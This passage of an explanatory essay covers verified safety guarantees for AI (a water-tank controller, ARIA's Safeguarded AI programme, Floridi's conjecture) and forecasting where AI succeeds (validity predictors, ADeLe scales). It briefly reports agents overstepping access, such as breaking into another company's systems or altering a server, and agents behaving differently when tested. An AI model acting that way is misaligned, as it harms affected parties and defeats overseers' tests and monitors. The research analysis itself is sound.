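A negative output turns the pump off. In this range $u$ is $1-x$, so it falls from 1 to 0 as the tank fills, and the network is safe. Anyone can check this with algebra for a network this small. For larger networks, verification programs can pass ranges through the layers instead of single numbers.

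As $x$ goes from 0 to 1, $a$ lies between 1 and 3, and $b$ between 0 and 3. These ranges give an upper bound of $3-0=3$ on $a-b$ and a lower bound of $1-3=-2$. The upper bound is correct but too loose to prove that the network never adds more than 2, because the method combines the highest $a$ with the lowest $b$, which occur at different water levels.

The builders can tighten the bound by splitting the range in half:

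| Range of $x$ | Range of $a$ | Range of $b$ | Bounds on $u$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 1 to 2 | 0 to 1.5 | −0.5 to 2 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 2 to 3 | 1.5 to 3 | −1 to 1.5 |

In both halves $u$ is at most 2, which completes the proof for these levels.

Larger networks make this much harder. If the inputs to a neuron have ranges of width $\Delta_j$ and weights $w_j$, the computed range for the neuron can be as wide as

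$$\sum_j |w_j|\,\Delta_j$$

If the absolute values of the weights into each neuron add up to 2, the width of the computed range can double at every layer, so a range of width 1 can grow to 1,024 after ten layers, even if the real output hardly changes. Splitting the input ranges soon becomes impractical too, because halving the ranges of 20 inputs gives more than a million cases. Methods that track how neurons depend on the same inputs get tighter bounds but need more computation. A loose bound never certifies an unsafe network, but it fails to certify many safe ones.

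Ammann accepts that it may be intractable to prove directly that a neural network will keep a power grid stable. She favours certificates, which are mathematical objects that make a property easier to check. The range from 10 to 90 centimetres is a very simple certificate. The verifier only has to establish that no single step leads out of the range, instead of following every possible history of the tank. For more complicated systems, engineers could train a second neural network to find a certificate and have a small, trusted program check it.

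### What the builders no longer need to understand

If a system checks every action its neural network proposes, its builders don't need to know anything about the network. Dalrymple and colleagues say the guarantee would hold even if the AI remained uninterpretable. People would have to understand the world model, the specification and the check. They wouldn't have to read the proof, because a few hundred lines of human-written code can check a proof.

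The builders of most of the earlier designs wanted instead to understand the system that makes the decisions. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that the world is often easier to describe than a good way of acting in it. The rules of chess, for example, are much simpler than a program that plays chess well. They grant that in some fields a readable decision-maker may be easier to build than a readable world model, and that only experience will show which is easier.

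The tank's builders can predict that the water will stay within its limits, but not what the network will do next. They also have no protection against harms they left out of the specification. For example, the network could switch the pump on and off every minute until the motor burns out, and each action would pass the check. If the builders could read the network, they might notice this behavior beforehand. Because they can't, they have to think of motor wear themselves and add it to the model.

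### Can anyone model the world well enough?

A one-line model is enough for the tank, but a model of the effects of a chatbot's advice would have to include the people who follow it. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest describing a set of things people might do without predicting which they will choose, as the tank model does with water use. This avoids the need for a complete theory of human behaviour, but a larger set leaves the AI with fewer safe actions. If people could draw off 6 centimetres a minute and the pump could add only 5, no controller could guarantee keeping water in the tank.

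They also propose to include the chance that the model is wrong. If that chance is at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, a proof about $n$ steps holds in the real world with probability at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

For a tank that acts once a minute, an $\varepsilon$ of one in a million gives a guarantee of at least 99.86% over a day. With one in a thousand, the guarantee falls to about 24%. The hard part is justifying a figure for $\varepsilon$, particularly when a capable AI may create situations nobody has seen before. Dalrymple and colleagues would therefore monitor the system as it runs and switch to a backup if the model's predictions fail. If people suddenly drew off 4 centimetres, for example, the monitor would detect that the tank model was wrong.

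Their boldest reply is that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably would need an accurate model of the world, so accurate enough models must be possible. This doesn't quite answer the objection, because people might be unable to audit the AI's model. A proof of safety also has to cover everything the AI might do, while a dangerous AI needs only one plan that works.

They are more convincing when they say that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a formal model at least makes those beliefs explicit. Regulators could then dispute a particular assumption, as they can with a nuclear plant.

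### Harms that are hard to define

Builders can measure a water level, but nobody has an agreed formula for harm. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harmful" advice has no sharp boundary, and that a measurable substitute may stop tracking harm once an AI optimises for it. One of their own examples is an AI that proposes ways to stabilise the climate without compromising the health of the ecosystem. That goal is stated in ordinary English, and most of the work would lie in turning it into mathematics.

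They reply that builders can sometimes specify the safety of a whole system even when they can't specify its parts. Nobody can define exactly which camera images contain a pedestrian, but engineers can require that a car not hit one. They also list narrower projects that would be useful on their own, such as DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens. They add that most approaches to AI safety need a formal statement of what the AI should do. That is true, but a company can train a chatbot on thousands of human ratings without defining harm precisely enough to prove anything about it.

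### Between the proof and the machine

Even with a good model and specification, the equipment may not behave as the mathematics assumes. If the tank's sensor sticks at 50 centimetres, the controller can follow the rule for that reading while the water overflows. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. One proposed remedy is to build up from simple sensors and chips that reveal any tampering and have their own proofs. The seL4 project accepts that some assumptions about the physical world will always remain. For example, a cosmic ray that changes a number in memory can make a correct program malfunction.

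Proofs about software also can't stop an attacker who persuades an employee to hand over a password. *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for research proposals from Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), estimates that only 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks comes from purely technical ones. Proofs can't prevent the other attacks, though they can free defenders to spend more time on them.

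### Floridi's trade-off

Floridi (2025), in *A Conjecture on a Fundamental Trade-Off between Certainty and Scope*, proposes that no AI system can be both provably free of error and very broad. If $f_M(x)$ is what a system $M$ returns for input $x$, and $\mathrm{Spec}(x)$ is the right answer, its certainty is

$$C(M)=1-\sup_x \Pr[f_M(x)\neq \mathrm{Spec}(x)]$$

The second term is the probability of error on the worst input. A system that answers a million questions correctly and always gets one wrong therefore has a certainty of 0. Scope is $S(M)=K(I)+K(O)$, where $K$ is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that can produce something, and $I$ and $O$ are the sets of possible inputs and outputs. Floridi conjectures that for every sufficiently expressive system

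$$C(M)\cdot S(M)\le k$$

where $k$ is the same constant for all of them. A system with a scope greater than $k$ would always have some chance of error, however much its builders improved it.

The formula doesn't yet capture the idea. Floridi sets $k$ below 1, but Kolmogorov complexity comes in whole bits, so the inequality would rule out certainty for every system it covers, however narrow. The formula also measures breadth badly. A very short program can list every text of up to a million characters, so this enormous set counts as simple, although Floridi takes a language model's scope to be very large. Floridi has already corrected mistakes in an earlier version. He presents the conjecture as open and suspects it may be only an empirical regularity.

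Floridi's claim fits the record so far as a rough generalisation, since people have complete proofs for pocket calculators and a kernel but not for chatbots. Floridi also cites Rice's theorem in support, but the theorem concerns arbitrary programs, and the builders of seL4 chose a program they could prove things about.

Builders can sometimes prove that a system meets a requirement even when it accepts a wide range of inputs. Ammann's letter *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (SoTA Letters) describes a new version of the file-compression library zlib. Its makers proved that compressing any file and then decompressing it returns exactly the original. That requirement fits in one sentence, even though the files can contain anything. Nobody can write a similar sentence for good legal advice. This suggests builders should worry less about how many inputs a system accepts than about whether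 anyone can define a correct output.

Floridi recommends surrounding a small verified core with broader, fallible parts. A car might have a verified braking controller and a neural network that interprets camera images. The proof would cover how the car brakes when the controller receives a warning, but not whether the network detects a child in the road.

### Britain's programme in 2026

ARIA has been testing these ideas since mid-2024 in a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple led at first. The original plan was to persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful systems only behind a verified "gatekeeper", by showing that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. By April 2025, nine teams were working on guarantees for safety-critical uses, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first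 AI* (2025).

The plan has changed since then. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that he had cancelled a competition to develop specialised AI for the programme because general models were improving so quickly that he expected them to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. The programme moved the £18 million set aside for the competition to its software tools. Dalrymple later became an adviser, and Ammann took over as director. In her plan of May 2026, she writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

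The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page, it dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems but will complete the first. The programme is spending £22 million on eight projects to prove that software and hardware are secure. The projects range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android phones. The call for proposals set out eight-week cycles in which an independent team would spend a week trying to break each result.

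Ammann still hopes to extend the work to power grids and medical devices before or after the programme ends in late 2027. For now, the work mainly uses AI to prove things about conventional software. That is useful, but it does little to test whether a highly capable AI can work under a proof of its own safety.

### Have AI-written proofs made verification cheaper?

ARIA puts the effort of verifying seL4 at about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or roughly 340 lines per person-year. AI could reduce this by finding the proofs, which is the hard part. Checking a proof is mechanical, and a small program will reject a faulty one whether a person or a language model wrote it, so nobody has to trust the model.

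Ordinary language models show signs of progress in writing programs together with proofs that the programs are correct. ARIA cites a benchmark of 12,504 specifications on which they succeeded in 82% of the tasks in the language Dafny, 44% in Verus/Rust and 27% in Lean. The makers of the new zlib also used general-purpose AI with no special training in proofs.

None of these results measures how much labour AI would save on a system like seL4, where one change can break invariants throughout the kernel. ARIA itself treats affordable verification at scale as a hypothesis for its new projects to test. The case that AI saves labour on proofs is already much stronger for small, well-specified programs.

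Even if proofs became easier to produce, people would still have to get the specifications right, which Ammann says "remains genuinely hard". For example, a program that returned every file unchanged, without compressing it, would satisfy the theorem about zlib.

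## Predictable AI: forecasting where a system will succeed

The proofs behind seL4 cover every input the kernel can receive, but nobody can write a specification that would allow such proofs for a chatbot or a self-driving car. In *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Lexin Zhou, José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues propose the easier goal of being able to say, before a system runs on a particular case, whether the result will be correct or safe. People don't have to know how the system works, and it doesn't have to succeed every time. If a delivery robot fails to bring a parcel, the researchers care less about explaining the failure than about whether anyone could have anticipated it.

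The main tool in Predictable AI is a validity predictor, a second model that estimates the chance of a good result. For a self-driving car, it might use the route and the weather to estimate the probability of a safe arrival. A validity predictor estimates the likely outcome directly from a description of the case, whereas Dalrymple's water-tank approach needs a model of how each action changes the world.

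This approach covers predicting Deep Blue's results and failures, but not its exact moves. People often don't want to know the exact output in advance. A company that asks a language model for a marketing speech may hope for surprising phrases, but want to know beforehand whether the speech will follow the outline and avoid offending anyone. When Schuff and colleagues asked people about predicting AI systems, one replied that if a system is too predictable, "I wonder what the point of having it is".

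### Cars with the same average

The researchers imagine six self-driving systems, each with an average performance of 62.5%. System A's failures depend on how winding the road is, and system B's depend on how foggy it is. Predicting C's and D's failures requires knowing both. No simple formula based on bends and fog can predict when E and F will fail.

To see why the pattern matters, suppose an operator has 800 trips to make, half on straight roads and half on winding ones.

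| System | Successes on 400 straight trips | Successes on 400 winding trips | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 392 | 108 | 500 (62.5%) |
| E | 250 | 250 | 500 (62.5%) |

If the operator accepts every trip, each system fails 300 times. If the operator refuses winding trips, A fails 8 times in 400, or 2% of the time. E fails 150 times in 400, the same rate as before. Refusing winding trips makes A much safer, but the operator also turns down 108 trips that A would have completed.

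Straight roads are A's validity envelope, the conditions under which people can expect it to work. Formally, the predicted success rate within the envelope must be high enough, and the predictor's error there must be low enough.

The researchers argue that builders should put predictability ahead of performance. Suppose another system, G, succeeds on 80% of trips, with no pattern to its failures. If it makes all 800 trips, it completes 640 and fails 160 times. A, restricted to straight roads, completes 392 and fails 8 times. If a failure does as much harm as $c$ successful trips do good, and refusing a trip costs nothing, A is the better choice when

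$$392-8c>640-160c$$

which is true if $c$ is more than about 1.6. A late parcel might not be that bad, but a crash would be far worse. Refusing a trip can also be costly, though. An ambulance service couldn't use A unless it had another way to reach patients on winding roads.

By the same reasoning, a trip with probability of success $p$ is worth accepting when $p-(1-p)c$ is positive, or when $p>c/(1+c)$. If a failure is 9 times as bad as a success is good, the operator should require a probability above 90%. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold rises to 99%, and A isn't reliable enough even on straight roads.

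### A formula for unpredictability

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* measures a system's unpredictability by the errors of the best available predictor. For a single case that doesn't depend on earlier ones, the definition is

$$\mathbb{Q}=\min_{\hat p\,\in\,\mathcal F_b}\ \mathbb{E}\big[S\big(\hat p(V\mid i,s,u),\,v\big)\big]$$

Here $i$ is the case, $s$ the system and $u$ the user. The predictor $\hat p$ gives probabilities for the possible results $V$, $v$ is the actual result, and $S$ is a penalty for a bad forecast. $\mathcal F_b$ is the set of predictors that people can build within a budget $b$, which may limit data, computing power or the number of inputs.

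One common penalty, the Brier score, is the square of the difference between the forecast and the result, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. A forecast of 0.98 gets a penalty of 0.0004 if the trip succeeds and about 0.96 if it fails. For system A, the best predictor that uses only the type of road forecasts 0.98 for straight roads and 0.27 for winding ones, with an average penalty of 0.11. For system E, the type of road doesn't help predict success, so the best forecast is 0.625 for every trip, with an average penalty of 0.23.

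Unpredictability therefore depends on what the forecaster knows. E would become more predictable if someone discovered that it failed mainly when the sun was low. But if a result is partly random, no amount of information will remove all the error. Even the best forecast for a coin that lands heads 70% of the time has an average penalty of 0.21.

A system that always fails is perfectly predictable, so builders have to consider performance as well. Even a simple system's failures can be hard to predict. Suppose a program labels every photograph "cat". Anyone can understand it and predict its output, but to predict its mistakes they have to know which photographs show cats, which is what the program was supposed to determine. The rule list for re-arrest has the same limitation.

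### Who should make the forecast?

The forecast can come from a person, from the system itself or from a separate model. Many AI systems already estimate their own confidence, but training on human preferences can make a language model's estimates less accurate. The system also has to run before it can produce an estimate. And if builders train a system both to succeed and to predict its own success, there may be a trade-off between the two.

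*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes an experiment that compared GPT-3's estimates of its own success with those of a separate predictor. Four versions of GPT-3 reformatted data from sources such as forms and spreadsheets. The predictor, a random forest, used details of each task and of the model. GPT-3's own estimates were slightly more accurate, with a Brier score (where lower is better) of 0.096 for the largest version, compared with 0.125 for the predictor. But the predictor could reject a task without running GPT-3.

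The researchers rejected tasks when the predictor gave less than a 1% chance of success. This avoided 46% of the failures and lost only 1.5% of the correct answers. Without this rule, the models would get 552 out of 1,000 tasks right and 448 wrong. The rule would remove 206 of the wrong answers and 8 of the right ones, raising the share of correct answers among those remaining from 55% to 69%. That would still leave 242 wrong answers. Raising the threshold would remove more of them, but also more correct answers.

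Predictors may add less when people already know a system's average success rate. In a competition where AI agents had to find rewards in a simulated environment, forecasts based on each agent's average had a Brier score of 0.176 (lower is better). Adding the reward's size, distance and position reduced the score to 0.154. One agent was more accurate than another but much less predictable, so an operator might reasonably have preferred the less accurate one.

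### When larger models made less predictable mistakes

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) tested whether better models make mistakes only on harder questions, as people might expect. It covered 32 models from OpenAI's GPT family, Meta's LLaMA family and the BLOOM family, with questions on addition, anagrams, cities, science and practical tasks such as changing a timetable. The researchers rated each question's difficulty from 0 to 100, based on how often people expected an average person to fail it. They also worded the instructions for each subject in 15 natural ways.

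The models got more answers wrong as the questions became harder for people, so human difficulty helped predict their errors. But no family had a range of easy questions on which its latest models never failed. Compared with its predecessor, GPT-4 improved mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty. Early models were so bad at arithmetic that nobody used them as calculators. Later models could add numbers of 50 digits or more, which gave people reason to trust them with simpler sums, but they could still get 3,913 + 92 wrong.

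Larger models and those with extra training to follow instructions also declined to answer less often. Later models tended to give a plausible wrong answer where an early model might produce something that was obviously not an answer. People who checked the answers often accepted wrong ones, even on questions they recognised as difficult. Their checking was reliable only for easy additions and a wider range of anagrams.

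Zhou and colleagues suggest that developers caused some of this by penalising answers that sounded uncertain. They propose training models to avoid mistakes on easy questions and to decline questions that are beyond them. Their study is now mainly of historical interest, because all the models date from 2023 or earlier and none used external tools or long written reasoning. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues later collected similar mistakes by OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but these individual examples don't show how common the problem was.

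### Rating what a task demands

In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) rate each test question on 18 scales rather than on a single measure of difficulty, which can't explain why a model handles hard chemistry questions but fails at simple puzzles. The scales include logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science, and how unusual the question is. The team first released the work in March 2025, and the latest version appeared in *Nature* in April 2026.

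The method has four steps:

1. A language model, GPT-4o, follows written instructions to rate each question from 0 to 5 on every scale.
2. The model under study answers 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, which the researchers took from 20 existing benchmarks (standard sets of test questions).
3. For each scale, the researchers fit a curve to the model's rate of success as the demand rises. The model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time, counting only questions whose other demands are no higher.
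4. A random forest learns to predict the model's success on a question from the 18 ratings and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess.

As a rule of thumb, about one person in $10^{l-1}$ can answer a question at level $l$, so about one in 100 can answer a level 3 question and one in 10,000 a level 5 question. The team based this rule on levels of education and hasn't calibrated every scale against real people, but GPT-4o's ratings agreed well with those of five of the researchers.

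The scales can explain results that otherwise look contradictory. GSM8K and the hard version of OlymMATH are both supposed to test mathematical reasoning, but a version of DeepSeek's R1 with 14 billion parameters answered 90.5% of GSM8K correctly and only 13.3% of the hard OlymMATH. The model had abilities of 4.5, 4.3 and 4.2 in quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning. A typical GSM8K question had demands of 2, 1 and 0 on these scales, while typical demands on the hard OlymMATH were around 4 and sometimes 5.

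To measure the forecasts, the researchers asked how well they separated successes from failures. If we pick one question the model got right and one it got wrong, the AUROC is the probability that the predictor gave the right one a higher chance of success. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Averaged over 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones, the results were:

- 0.84 for new questions from familiar tasks
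- 0.81 for tasks missing from the predictor's training data
- 0.75 for entire benchmarks missing from that data

The predicted probabilities were also close to the actual success rates, with an average error of 0.01 for familiar tasks and 0.04 for unfamiliar benchmarks. For comparison, the team trained a language model to forecast success directly from the text of each question. It did about as well on familiar tasks but worse on unfamiliar ones, and took about 300 hours on a graphics processor. The random forest took about four seconds per model on a laptop chip, after GPT-4o had rated the questions.

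Microsoft's summary *ADeLe*, named after the set of rated questions, claims that forecasts for models such as GPT-4o are about 88% accurate on new tasks. This figure appears to be a misreading of GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88, which applies to familiar tasks and isn't a percentage of correct forecasts. The ADeLe Team reports an AUROC of 0.85 for GPT-4o on unfamiliar tasks.

An AUROC of 0.75 is useful for choosing which model should answer a question, but it is weak protection against a dangerous mistake. Given one question the model gets right and one it gets wrong, the predictor ranks the failure above the success a quarter of the time. The AUROC could also be lower outside the experiment. The researchers left out tasks with several valid answers, and removed about 12% of the remaining questions because two language models didn't clearly agree on whether GPT-4o had answered them correctly. They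 had few questions at level 5 or above, and the ADeLe Team acknowledges that developers have released much more powerful models and agents since March 2025.

The scales give people a reason for a failure, such as the model having too little logical reasoning ability for the question. This is more informative than a probability alone, but it doesn't give them an understanding of what the system's parts do. An ability score of 4.3 summarises a model's past answers and can be calculated without finding anything in the network that corresponds to it.

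### Forecasts from the scale of training

Companies also make forecasts about models they haven't trained yet. They want to know whether a very expensive training run will be worth the money, so they train smaller models and extend the trend. For a given kind of model, the loss on new text falls steadily as training uses more computing power, $C$. A simple version of this relationship is

$$L(C)=a\,C^{-b}$$

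where $a$ and $b$ come from the smaller models. If $b$ is 0.05, ten times as much computing power reduces the loss by about 11%. A loss of 3.00 would fall to 2.67, and another tenfold increase would bring it to 2.38. Researchers have found similar trends for the amount of text and the number of weights.

These forecasts can be very accurate, but they predict the average loss over all the tokens in a text. Suppose 10 tokens in every 1,000 are answers to sums, and a model's probability for the correct answer rises from 1% to 90%. The loss on each of those tokens falls by 4.5, but the average loss falls by only 0.045. The model has learned arithmetic, but the change in the average is small enough to overlook. The forecasts also don't cover whether the model will use an ability safely.

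Researchers sometimes forecast scores on particular tests instead, but a score depends on the mix of questions. One of Meta's models got 62% on a selection of natural-science questions. Zhou and colleagues point out that repeating the hardest questions often enough would lower this to below 40% without making the model any less able. Even a correct forecast of the score can leave out how many of the other questions the model will answer incorrectly and how many it will decline. In the 2024 experiments, models trained with more computing power gave more correct answers but not fewer incorrect ones, because they declined fewer questions.

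### New situations, long tasks and tests

A validity predictor learns from past results, so it can go wrong when conditions change. Suppose the operator of system A collected all its records in summer. In winter, snow covers the markings on straight roads, and A's success rate there falls from 98% to 70%. The predictor's only input is whether the road is straight, so it still forecasts 98%. If the operator relies on that forecast and sends A on 400 of these trips, 120 will fail instead of the predicted 8. Monitoring would reveal the problem, but only after some of the trips had failed.

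Long autonomous tasks are harder to forecast because an agent's own actions can change its situation. A company might correctly predict that an agent can repair a bug, but not that it will try to do so by altering another team's server. The full definition in *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* allows for this, because it bases forecasts on the whole history of events and lets people choose how far ahead to look. But the experiments it describes mostly concern single tasks or averages. A second check, after the agent proposes an action but before the action takes effect, could catch the change to the server.

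The research organisation METR rates a model by the length of the tasks it can complete about half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. The ADeLe team found that this length strongly predicted success, but argued that forecasts improve when they include a task's other demands. For example, a four-hour task that is mostly copying makes very different demands from four hours of original mathematics.

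*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) proposes more direct measures for agents. One runs each of $T$ tasks several times, finds the share of successes $\hat p_t$ for each, and computes

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2\hat p_t-1)^2$$

An agent that always succeeds on five tasks and always fails on another five has a consistency of 1. An agent that succeeds half the time on all ten has the same average success rate but a consistency of 0. An operator can learn which tasks to give the consistent agent, as with system A and winding roads. Predictability is a separate measure of whether the confidence an agent expresses matches its results. A close match would help someone decide when to check the agent's work, but the measure relies on the agent's self-estimates, which training can distort.

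Builders can use all of these measures and still overlook the behaviour they most need to predict. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, which OpenAI had not anticipated.

Forecasts can also fail if a system behaves differently in tests than in real use. Suppose an agent breaks a safety rule in 1% of tests but in 20% of real uses, because it can tell the two apart. A predictor trained on the tests will estimate the risk at about 1%, and more tests of the same kind will make builders more confident in the wrong number. Records of real use would correct the estimate, but for the most serious failures, builders need a warning before real use begins.

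### Can people predict well without understanding?

Critics can argue that these are all the same problem. A predictor finds patterns in past results but doesn't identify their causes, so nobody can tell which patterns will hold when conditions change. An engineer who knew that system A steered by the painted lines could have foreseen trouble in snow without data from any winter trips. Likewise, if researchers could find the part of a model that detects when it is being tested, they might foresee that its test results would be misleading.

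Defenders of the general scales can reply that understanding how models work has so far helped predict very little at scale. OpenAI's researchers foresaw that a small model would miscount brackets, but they had to train it specially and study a circuit for one narrow task. The general scales gave useful forecasts of how 15 models, whose workings nobody could explain, would do on thousands of varied questions. Someone deciding this week whether to use a chatbot for a particular job will get more help from the scales.

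The reply is strong for ordinary questions like those in the records, but weaker for rare and serious failures, which may have left no records to learn from. The bracket prediction covered only one small fault, but it concerned inputs unlike those the researchers had studied, and a validity predictor is least reliable on such inputs.

Builders can combine interpretability with prediction, and *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* lists the use of interpretability findings as an open question. An engineer who learns that a self-driving car steers by painted lines can add the lines' visibility to the predictor's inputs. The operator could then immediately start refusing trips on snow-covered roads, and use supervised test drives to find out how much snow the car can handle.
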